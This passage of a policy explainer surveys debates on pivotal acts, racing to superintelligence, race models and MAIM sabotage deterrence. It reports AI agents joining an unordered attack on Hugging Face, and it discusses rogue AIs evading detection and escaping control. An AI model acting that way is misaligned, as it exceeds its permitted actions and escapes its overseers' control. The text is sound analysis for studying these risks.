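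Other readers raised practical problems with the immune system. It would wreck innocent people's computers if its threshold for firing were too low, or miss a careful AI if the threshold were too high. Newer AIs might learn to evade it unless engineers updated it, and a hostile AI could attack the updates. One reader asked what would happen if a US-based system located a rogue AI in China or Russia. Firing on it would be an attack on a nuclear power unless that country had joined the scheme.

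Yudkowsky's questions are fair, but they apply equally to his own example. If an AGI burned every GPU once, people could make more. To keep the world safe, the AGI's owners would have to keep burning them, and so decide indefinitely who could own a powerful computer. A company would then be running the world dictatorship that he accuses Critch of overlooking. Critch's version at least gives other people a chance to refuse, but neither he nor his defenders named a process that governments would plausibly accept and that would also stop every dangerous project.

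Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, was friendlier to the search for alternatives and said that humanity should choose a process if it turned out to be the most likely to succeed. But he worried that a plan with many steps and actors would be harder to check for flaws. He also expected committees to slow the most careful developer at the worst moment, when less careful ones were about to catch up. He compared this with the early days of the COVID-19 pandemic, when American regulators blocked tests for the virus. This reduced the potential harm from bad tests, but the resulting shortage of tests caused far more harm.

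Bensinger particularly disliked making pivotal acts shameful to talk about. If there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need one, he argued, people should be free to study the possibility in advance. This is compatible with most of what Critch says, because scholars can discuss a plan without a company adopting it. Bensinger and Critch disagree mainly about the odds. Bensinger estimated that if anything saved the future, there was a 2–5% chance it would be a process. A critic in the same discussion gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance. Neither could measure these chances, and their estimates mostly reflect how differently they expected AI to develop.

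Another reader, commenting on Critch's earlier post, described a trade-off between technical ability and political power. Someone with an unlimited amount of either would not need the other, but real plans need some of both. On this view, a pivotal act is the option left to someone who has given up on politics almost entirely.

### Help without a decisive act

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, calls the notion of a pivotal act misguided. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts about half of Yudkowsky's case, including that AI could irreversibly take power from humanity and that a ban would be very hard to negotiate. But he argues that safe AI could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research and producing convincing evidence of the risk. It could also use up the "free energy" that a dangerous AI would need to grow explosively.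 For example, if safe AIs had already repaired most insecure computers and taken most of the easy ways to make money online, a rogue AI would have few of either left to exploit.

No single measure of this kind has to be decisive. If six independent measures each cut the risk by 30%, only about 12% of it would remain. But the measures may not be independent. A sufficiently capable AI might get past all six in the same way, and then they would achieve almost nothing. Yudkowsky expects the dangerous system to be that capable, while Christiano expects a long period of gradually stronger AIs, during which people can learn from failures and use the weaker systems.

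Christiano also thinks people could check more of an AI's work than Yudkowsky thinks they could, because verifying a good idea is much easier than having it in almost every field. If he is right, a developer could safely use an AI that is better than its staff at inventing things, and the conflict between strength and trust would be less severe. His argument seems more convincing for a proof or an experiment than for a swarm of tiny machines, because engineers might need years to establish that the machines would attack only GPUs and not, for example, the AI's off switch.

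His most damaging objection is that an AI company strong enough to take away everyone's computers would be strong enough to dictate a new world order. Governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond. The company would also have trouble keeping its plan secret, because the people who built its machines might talk. A company that planned a pivotal act might therefore provoke the kind of preventive attack that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between states. The same objection applies to a country that seeks a decisive lead, except that a country can defend itself.

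Christiano admits that an agreement to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards. But he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should find even a poor chance of agreement attractive.

### How long the act would last

A pivotal act that only delayed other projects would help only if people used the delay well. In *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, a discussion of whether destroying all the chip factories would count as pivotal, one participant says that the world ten years later would be different but not obviously better. Another answers that if AI were going to kill everybody within six months to two years, ten more years would give people five to twenty times as long to solve alignment.

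The end of a delay could also be more dangerous than its beginning. Suppose the number of chips needed to build a dangerous AI halved every year as methods improved. A project that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about 100 after ten years, and many more people could afford those. This example may be too pessimistic, since research would probably slow without good hardware to test it on. But it shows why Yudkowsky insists that software progress would have to stop as well.

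Even an AGI that blocked all rivals permanently might not give its owners much time. Sick people would want the cures that a stronger AI could discover, governments would want control of the existing one, and the company's staff might disagree about what to do next. Under that pressure, the owners might rush to build a more powerful successor. They would have to choose its goals quickly, and a bad choice could be as disastrous as the accident they had prevented.

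### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI offered almost the reverse of a pivotal act. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

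A developer that stood aside would lower the total risk of disaster as much as an attack that permanently removed that developer, but without the risk of war. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor was safe enough to deserve help, and if two companies each considered itself the responsible one, neither would stand aside.

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has never invoked the clause. By late 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasts made the trigger look close, yet OpenAI and its main competitors were all still racing. Because the clause requires nothing of OpenAI until the last two years of a race, it is weak evidence of what OpenAI will do then.

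### Judgements since 2025

The fullest recent reappraisal is *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, written in about April 2026 by a pseudonymous author, lc, who is not an alignment researcher. In it, lc still agrees with most of Yudkowsky's points but finds his talk of pivotal acts misleading, because it leads people to overestimate how powerful an AI must be before it can help. An AI might persuade legislators of the danger, or help to align its successor, without being able to burn all the world's GPUs. Overall, lc concludes that four years of progress have fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. Companies now train models on many short tasks and use them alongside people, much as Christiano expected.

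People still disagree about whether a developer can give an AI only the skills it wants. The review says that Yudkowsky's remark about red and blue cars was wrong in the way that matters, because companies spend billions training models for particular jobs, and the models improve much faster at those jobs than at others. Critics in the comments replied that models trained as software engineers have also become good lawyers, and that software engineering is itself a skill one might not want a dangerous AI to have. Training can favour one skill over another, but nobody seems able to make a model far better at alignment research while leaving it harmless at everything else.

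The review came out about three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents were nowhere near capable of a pivotal act, but hundreds of them joined an attack that nobody had ordered. That should reduce confidence in Christiano and lc's hope of using AI that is strong enough to be useful but still safe. Yet the break-in also gave the public a clear warning while people could still respond, which Yudkowsky had thought less likely than his critics did. The AI employees who asked the American government in 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development were trying something close to what Critch had recommended, though they do not yet have an agreement.

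Yudkowsky now puts his public effort into politics. In 2023 he called for a treaty that states would enforce by airstrike if necessary, and lc cites his newest book, written with Nate Soares, as evidence that governments could halt AI development if they were serious. That seems to conflict with a simple reading of *AGI Ruin*, which says that people can't just decide not to build AGI. One of lc's readers pointed out that Yudkowsky had meant only that restraint buys time. By that standard, a treaty and a pivotal act both only buy time, but a treaty doesn't require anyone to build the dangerous AI first.

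## Would it be safer for one country or alliance to win the race?

A government could attempt roughly what Yudkowsky imagined a company doing, and it would have an army to protect the project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that the United States and its democratic allies must reach superintelligence first, and well ahead of China, partly for military reasons but also because he thinks only a comfortable lead would let anyone build the technology safely.

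### The case for winning

Aschenbrenner's military argument starts from the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its soldiers had had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that speed, a two-year lead in AI would amount to at least a twenty-year lead in weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks the leader in AI could also disarm a nuclear power, for instance with swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage its missiles. Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes apply fully to this claim.

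Aschenbrenner's argument about safety is more original. He expects developers to meet new problems once an intelligence recursion is under way. They might need to stop for six months to make sure they could still control the systems, or move much of their compute from making AI stronger to making it trustworthy. A country two years ahead could "cash in" parts of its lead, as he puts it, to do this and still stay ahead. A country two months ahead would probably keep racing for fear of what its rival might do.

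He considers a safety treaty fanciful. Any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also realise that a few months' delay might leave it behind for good, so each side would be tempted to break the agreement and would expect the other to do the same. He would prefer the winner to set the rules instead. He says America did this with nuclear weapons, by offering help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build bombs. That account omits the Soviet Union, which drafted the non-proliferation treaty with the United States while the two were bitter rivals.

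Aschenbrenner thinks it matters who wins because a dictator with obedient robot soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt. Such a dictatorship might be permanent, unlike every past one. He says he prefers democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a gentler version in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI and then offer terms backed by military power, including a share of the benefits for countries that supported it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Amodei's call for "robust military superiority" and his hope for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies without an equal rival.

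American AI companies compete mainly with one another. If OpenAI stopped for six months to work on safety, Anthropic or Google would overtake it long before China did. The United States can therefore use its lead over China for safety work only if somebody can make all the American developers slow down together. A single national project could do that, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has proposed that Congress establish and fund one like the project that built the atomic bomb.

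### What the advocates have done since

Aschenbrenner later ran a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, reports that the fund collapsed in July 2026 and sold its portfolio to Citadel, a large investment firm, but returned by August with a $400 million bet. According to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, and Aschenbrenner still told investors that superintelligence was only two years away. The losses are weak evidence about his strategy, because an investor who is right about a technology can still misjudge share prices.

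*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He expected the US government to become much more security-minded as AI advanced, but it made commercial deals and loosened export controls. The review adds that research on deceptive behaviour in AI models weakens the case for his optimism about safety. His strategy depends heavily on politics, because a lead improves safety only if a government or company chooses to use the extra time for safety work.

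Amodei now writes about slowing down. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*, Amodei's latest essay, the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out five things that AI legislation should include and lists steps Anthropic has taken on its own. This may be less of a reversal than it looks, since Aschenbrenner argues that the purpose of a lead is to let the leader slow down.

The US government adopted the Commission's language more readily than its plan. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in the title, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) found in *Against racing to AGI* that governments were still investing relatively little in frontier AI, which is unlikely to have been the case if the US had begun a second Manhattan Project.

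In 2026, RAND published a more cautious strategy called "Freedom of Action", which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. Its premise is that nobody knows how the approach to superintelligence will go. RAND therefore recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, by finding out what AI systems at home and abroad can do, developing technology to verify possible agreements, and preparing emergency plans. The strategy still seeks an American advantage, but it preserves the option of the treaty that Aschenbrenner rules out.

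### Export controls and the time they buy

A country or alliance can try to lengthen its lead by speeding up its own AI development or by slowing its rival's, which export controls are meant to do. The United States began restricting sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but it has since relaxed the rules several times, for example by letting the chip designer Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take these relaxations as a sign that the American government is not consistently racing.

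Aschenbrenner never expected the controls to be enough. By 2024 Chinese factories could make the same grade of chip as Nvidia's A100, which was then a few years old. He estimated that Huawei's version cost only two to three times as much as an equivalent Nvidia chip for the same performance. For the largest data centres he expected electricity to be scarcer than chips, and in the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. He also thought security at American laboratories was so poor that it would be trivial for China to steal their algorithms or the weights of a finished model.

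Controls also weaken with time, even if governments enforce them just as strictly. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), models how this happens. Once a developer has demonstrated an AI capability, copying it becomes cheaper because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. People try to acquire the capability when it is worth more to them than it costs, so more of them try as the cost falls. The authorities then have to stop more and more people, and may eventually be unable to keep up.

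For example, suppose it costs $1 billion to copy a capability today and the cost halves every year. A buyer with $125 million must wait three years. If export controls quadruple the price, he must wait five. If they multiply it by eight, he must wait only six, because each extra year of delay requires another doubling. Sytsma concludes that such measures delay access for a limited time. He recommends using that time to build defences and to control whatever else a person needs to do harm with AI, which for a biological weapon might be laboratory materials.

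A fixed delay is more useful in a race than this makes it sound. Two years only postpones failure if a government wants to keep a dangerous capability away from terrorists for good, but it is enough if the government wants to stay two years ahead of China, as long as its own developers keep advancing and China can't make up the difference by theft.

The lead had some practical value in late 2026. After AI-assisted advances in cryptography and hacking, American security agencies and eight large technology companies urged everyone to move quickly to new forms of encryption. Mowshowitz argues that such discoveries could have had terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models had not been well ahead. Defenders got some warning because the developers who reached the new capabilities first were willing to share it. But those developers had to give up almost nothing to warn people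 about encryption, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a leader being willing to stop improving its AI for half a year.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) presents a model that can be used to work out how much a lead would improve safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

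A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than willingness to take risks.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each team then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. But if it would have won anyway, it has raised the chance of disaster by ε. It stops cutting when the expected gain, *es*ε/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/*n*. This gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

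The formula explains why additional rivals are dangerous. The more teams there are, the less likely each is to win anyway, so the less it has to lose by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
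|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

More rivals don't always make a race more dangerous. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than one.

Knowledge of rivals' capabilities does harm because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Suppose that everyone's capability is public and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can draw level by choosing *s* − Δ. Winning at that level would be worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore gives up as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so that is the most safety the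 leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to catch up.

The model gives Aschenbrenner some support, because a leader that doubles its lead can take twice the precautions, up to the maximum. But safety also depends on the runner-up's enmity, since it equals the lead, Δ, divided by that enmity, *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and a runner-up that hates to lose (*e* = 1), the risk of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead reduces it to 40%, and so does halving the runner-up's enmity. Amodei's offer to share the benefits might therefore do as much for safety as the military superiority he favors, though talk of an "eternal 1991" would increase enmity in Beijing. Export controls would not reduce the risk in the model if they increased the lead and the runner-up's enmity in the same proportion.

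Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out spies, saboteurs, treaties, and teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. Each team sets its safety level only once. But they suggest that coordination could let teams agree to be safer than competition would allow. They add that secrecy, though sometimes safer in a race, can make it harder to build the trust needed for such an agreement.

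### The Manhattan trap

A large lead could itself become dangerous if the countries that are behind can attack. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions behind racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their survival. On those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories while they still could.

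Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious danger of war, and find a problem with each:

1. The rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have nobody to beat.
2. The United States might keep its progress secret. But a project that size would be visible in its electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
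3. China might hold back because it thought it could win. But then the race would be close, with no lead to spend on safety.

Better security wouldn't help much. It could protect the American lead by stopping Chinese spies from stealing the weights, but force may then be China's only remaining option. Strict security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

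The first of the three ways out is better than they allow. Aschenbrenner claims that the Chinese government has not yet recognized the importance of AGI but will. A country that believed this could sensibly build a lead in the meantime, because by the time China became alarmed it might be too late to attack. The trap works only if China understands the danger while it can still act. An American government would have to guess when China will understand it, while leaders of the AI industry regularly announce that superintelligence is near.

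The assumptions also imply dangers inside the United States. A lead is decisive only if the AI improves too fast for any rival or coalition to catch up, and methods of control are most likely to fail at that speed. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's if it escaped. If it remained obedient, the few people who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over China, which would make a coup far easier. Aschenbrenner hopes that the American constitutional tradition would hold, but Katzke and Futerman point out that a hasty, secret project would weaken the checks he relies on.

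They admit that a rational government might race anyway. In one of their examples, American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it and either loses control of it or uses it to dominate them. On those figures, the United States should build. But the example leaves out the other two dangers, war and a seizure of power at home. If each had an independent 10% chance of ruining the project, the total risk of building would be about 27%, and holding back would be safer.

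Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. An advocate of racing would say that winning alone is worth far more than 2. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the other country did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma.

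### Would the leader spend the lead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also wrote the later paper with Rendall, dispute the idea that a winner could make AI safe by solving alignment. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as something as bad as 100 million deaths. AI systems with the wrong goals might take over. Someone might use obedient AI to seize the world. A frightened rival might start a preventive war. A series of smaller disruptions might add up to a collapse. Or people might gradually hand over so many decisions to well-behaved AI systems that they lose control of their societies. Technical work on alignment directly addresses only the first of these. Preventing the other four requires laws, negotiations and public debate. These are slow, and a race would make them more secretive.

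Racing also makes technical safety work harder. Much safety research consists of tests that show whether a model is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a test is of little use to a developer who is under too much competitive pressure to stop when the model fails it. And if a race makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models and use it for safety research before the next one arrives.

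Advocates of racing reply that researchers can't learn to control advanced AI without having advanced AI to study, and that strong models will do much of the research themselves. These are reasons to keep developing AI, but not to hurry through each stage. The argument for a lead is also strongest if the leader races early and slows down later, so judging it fairly requires considering whether the leader is likely to slow down.

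There is little sign that it would be safer. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would prioritize safety once it was ahead. The Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. They also object that his plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable harm.

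A lead might also be too small to give dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. The owner of a level 30 AI might dominate rivals at level 15 but not those at level 29, though advocates of racing tend to assume that some level gives its owner dominance over everyone below it. If dominance depends on the size of the gap, the leader would need to be far ahead, and theft alone could prevent that. AI companies' security was generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 in 2025, on a separate scale where level 5 means being able to withstand the best-resourced state hackers.

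Rendall and colleagues describe three risks: war, loss of control, and the United States losing the race. The last gets the least attention, though at most one country can win. They worry that a race would encourage weaker nuclear powers to let AI decide when to launch, as the Soviet Union's semi-automatic "dead hand" system partly did. Each side might also misjudge the other's strength, because governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. If an American drive for superintelligence led China to start its own, the United States would have brought all three risks on itself.

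### Is China racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that whether to race depends on how China would respond. They give each country a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but it is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. On these payoffs alone, a government that is at all unsure whether China will hold back should race.

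Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing makes the other side more likely to race. Suppose there were an 80% chance that China would hold back if America did, but only a 20% chance if America raced. Restraint would then be worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to America, and racing 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If China were equally likely to race either way, restraint would lose its advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they consider that unrealistic.

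Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, goes further and concludes that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He finds no support for it in China's public rhetoric, or in what is known of its investment and concentration of resources. Much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which want less regulation. Some of the lobbyists may believe what they say, but they also gain from it, as arms makers gained from exaggerated threats in the past.

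Other evidence also suggests that governments are not racing to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that researchers still move between countries and that developers publish the weights of many frontier models, while the atomic bomb was developed without such openness. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably not let its companies give away their best work.

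The evidence against him comes mostly from Chinese companies. DeepSeek has said since its early days that its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge an NBC News report from the following month that China was starting to talk about the subject. These companies' ambitions don't prove that the Chinese state is racing, just as OpenAI's don't prove that the US government is, but they make it harder to call the idea an American invention. A secret state programme might also leave few traces in public rhetoric, but Katzke and Futerman expect any serious project to show in construction and electricity use, which would be harder to hide.

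China could also erode an American lead without racing. If it were content to stay a few months behind by copying published methods, distilling American models or stealing weights, the United States would have little time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner's strategy would then fail even if Ó hÉigeartaigh were right about China's intentions. But a follower with no plan to dominate anyone might be willing to slow down if the leader did. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China was not yet taking AGI seriously. If that is still true, an American crash programme is one of the things most likely to change it.

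## How would deterrence by sabotage work?

A country that tried to build superintelligence first might provoke its rivals into attacking its data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues propose using this threat as a deterrent. If every government expected its rivals to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence, none would think an attempt worth making. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Hendrycks directs the research organisation CAIS, whose *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes deterrence as one of three parts of the strategy, alongside competitiveness and nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states.

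### From fear to restraint

Suppose American developers are about to hand all their AI research over to AI systems. The Chinese government has reason to sabotage the project whether or not the developers would keep control of the result. American leaders can foresee that they would spend billions on something China would disable before it was complete, so they would do better to hold back or negotiate. The same reasoning applies with the countries reversed.

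In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the early steps as an extension of what governments already do. Governments spy on foreign technology and prepare cyberattacks to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments would readily do the same to a rival's AI. They also think today's AI projects are easy to sabotage, which other analysts dispute.

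They argue that a promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not break the chain, because Russia, for example, would not believe it. Patell and Guest look for promises that rivals might believe, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification that governs an AI's behaviour, or using hardware to deny an AI certain capabilities. Delaney suggests that the AI could also block any attempt to build a successor without the same safeguard. But he finds it hard to imagine anything that would bind a country once it was too strong for anyone to punish.

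### The ladder and the stabilising measures

Responses to a dangerous project would form an escalation ladder, from espionage and covert sabotage up to physical strikes and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest responses gives the other side a chance to back down, and harsher ones may prove unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain the ladder to one another in advance, so that a country that discovers tampering in a data centre doesn't mistake it for the start of a general war.

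They propose several measures to keep the arrangement stable:

1. Stated thresholds. Governments would tell each other which AI projects they could not tolerate. The main example is an intelligence recursion, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research.
2. Remote data centres. If the largest ones stood far from cities, an attack would kill fewer people and the victim might be less likely to escalate.
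3. No hardening. If a country began moving its AI under a mountain, rivals might decide to attack before it finished. Each side would therefore leave its projects somewhat exposed.
4. Inspections. Rivals could check where chips are and what a data centre is doing, perhaps with AI inspectors to protect commercial secrets. This would make it less likely that somebody bombed an ordinary chatbot service by mistake.
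5. Joint off-switches. Each side could hold a means of halting a dangerous project, so that nobody would need a missile to do it.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, since spies and hackers could begin on their own, but that the more stable versions need verification and enforcement. They hope it would hold for some years, until governments could build something more dependable.

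Leaving projects open to sabotage makes nonproliferation, another part of the strategy, harder. A data centre that China's best hackers can enter may also be open to a criminal gang with a good enough AI. Delaney points out that a supporter of MAIM should not want AI companies to reach security level 5, which would keep out the best-resourced state hackers. The companies would have to aim for security that stops terrorists but not the Chinese state, and keep adjusting it as AI made everyone better at hacking. Off-switches also have a drawback, because a government could use one in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

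### Three policies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as better than three other policies. One is to leave AI developers alone, without mandatory safety tests or export controls, and let them publish their best models' weights. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would give terrorists and rival states dangerous abilities and do nothing to prevent a recursion.

They also reject a voluntary moratorium, which they expect to collapse. But a threat to sabotage any recursion is a moratorium on recursion, backed by force. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this connection. They argue that wary rivals won't agree to stop unless they can detect and block violations, and that a government will build the tools to do so only if it has a pressing reason.

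The last policy is a monopoly, such as the American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object to it on much the same grounds as Katzke and Futerman's Manhattan trap argument. But Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries should avoid the race, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the threat of attack and set rules for it.

### Nuclear deterrence and MAIM compared

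A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, but a country practising MAIM would sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project before it was finished. Most of the other differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence follow from this.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Launching a nuclear attack | Making a bid for superintelligence |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
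| Purpose of the response | To make the attacker suffer | To make the project fail |
| Who must identify whom | The victim must identify the attacker | The saboteur must identify the project |
| What must survive a first strike | Enough weapons to hit back | Nothing, if the saboteur acts in time |
| Visibility of the forbidden act | Sensors can detect missiles in flight | Rivals must piece it together from espionage |
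| Reliability of the response | Devastation is almost certain | Nobody knows |
| How long it must last | Indefinitely | Some years |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason for acting early. Suppose a nuclear first strike has probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, an upfront cost of I, and a further cost of D if it fails and the enemy retaliates. The strike is worth launching only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success requires a prize of only about 12, but one with a 10% chance requires 910. Well-hidden missiles lower π, which makes both sides willing to wait. In the paper's model of an AGI race, waiting offers no such protection, because a rival with obedient AGI dominates in every field and leaves the loser nothing to retaliate with. If the rival's AGI is not obedient, the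 loser shares the disaster.

Fearon would reject the assumption of total dominance, since he thinks hidden nuclear weapons would still protect a country from an AI-enabled enemy. If he is right, China has much less need to attack an American project. Nuclear weapons also weaken MAIM because a saboteur has to worry about America's arsenal, which still works until superintelligence arrives.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible violation, reliable attribution, and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful: means of retaliation that would survive a first strike, a strike that would succeed, and continued human control of the technology.

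Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this holds MAIM to the standards of a different system. A saboteur who stops a project in time doesn't need to be able to retaliate after being hit. Attribution doesn't matter either, because the likelihood of sabotage can deter developers even if they don't know who will commit it. They compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

That answers two of the seven points. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article makes a similar defence but concedes that poor visibility and uncertain success make MAIM less stable than MAD. The claim about attribution also fits badly with the ladder, whose lower rungs are supposed to show a rival that somebody objects to what it is doing. Anonymous sabotage may stop a project, but if a spoiled training run looks like a software fault, the rival won't learn that anyone objects. If the Americans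 suspect sabotage but can't trace it, they may blame China for something Russia did, and they won't know whom to negotiate with, so a saboteur who wants to bargain has to identify himself.

### Red lines that may come too late

In *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025), David Abecassis accepts much of the case for MAIM, including that governments can't be expected to do nothing while others develop AI without limits. But he tests the plan against seven conditions for deterrence and finds serious problems with most of them. Three of the conditions concern the red line: everyone must know where it is, rivals must be able to see when somebody crosses it, and nobody must be able to do what it is meant to prevent without crossing it.

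He thinks a red line at fully automated AI research leaves almost no margin for error. By then the dangerous system is already running, and it might become decisive before foreign spies understand what they are seeing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to act. But in that time a rival state would have to notice the recursion, convince its political leaders, and climb the ladder slowly enough for the other side to respond. If each of four rungs took six weeks, the climb would take nearly six months.

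A developer could also approach the line gradually, which strategists call salami slicing. By late 2026 AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but people were still involved in it at both companies. Suppose a company let AI do 99% of the work but had a scientist approve each experiment with a click. The company could argue that the research wasn't fully autonomous, and a rival would have to decide whether to risk war by acting anyway.

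Governments could forbid the abilities that make recursion possible, but Abecassis sees three difficulties with that:

1. A model that is very good at programming, which companies want to sell, is probably also good at AI research.
2. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.
3. They can add abilities after the main training run, so a model that passed its tests might not stay within the limits.

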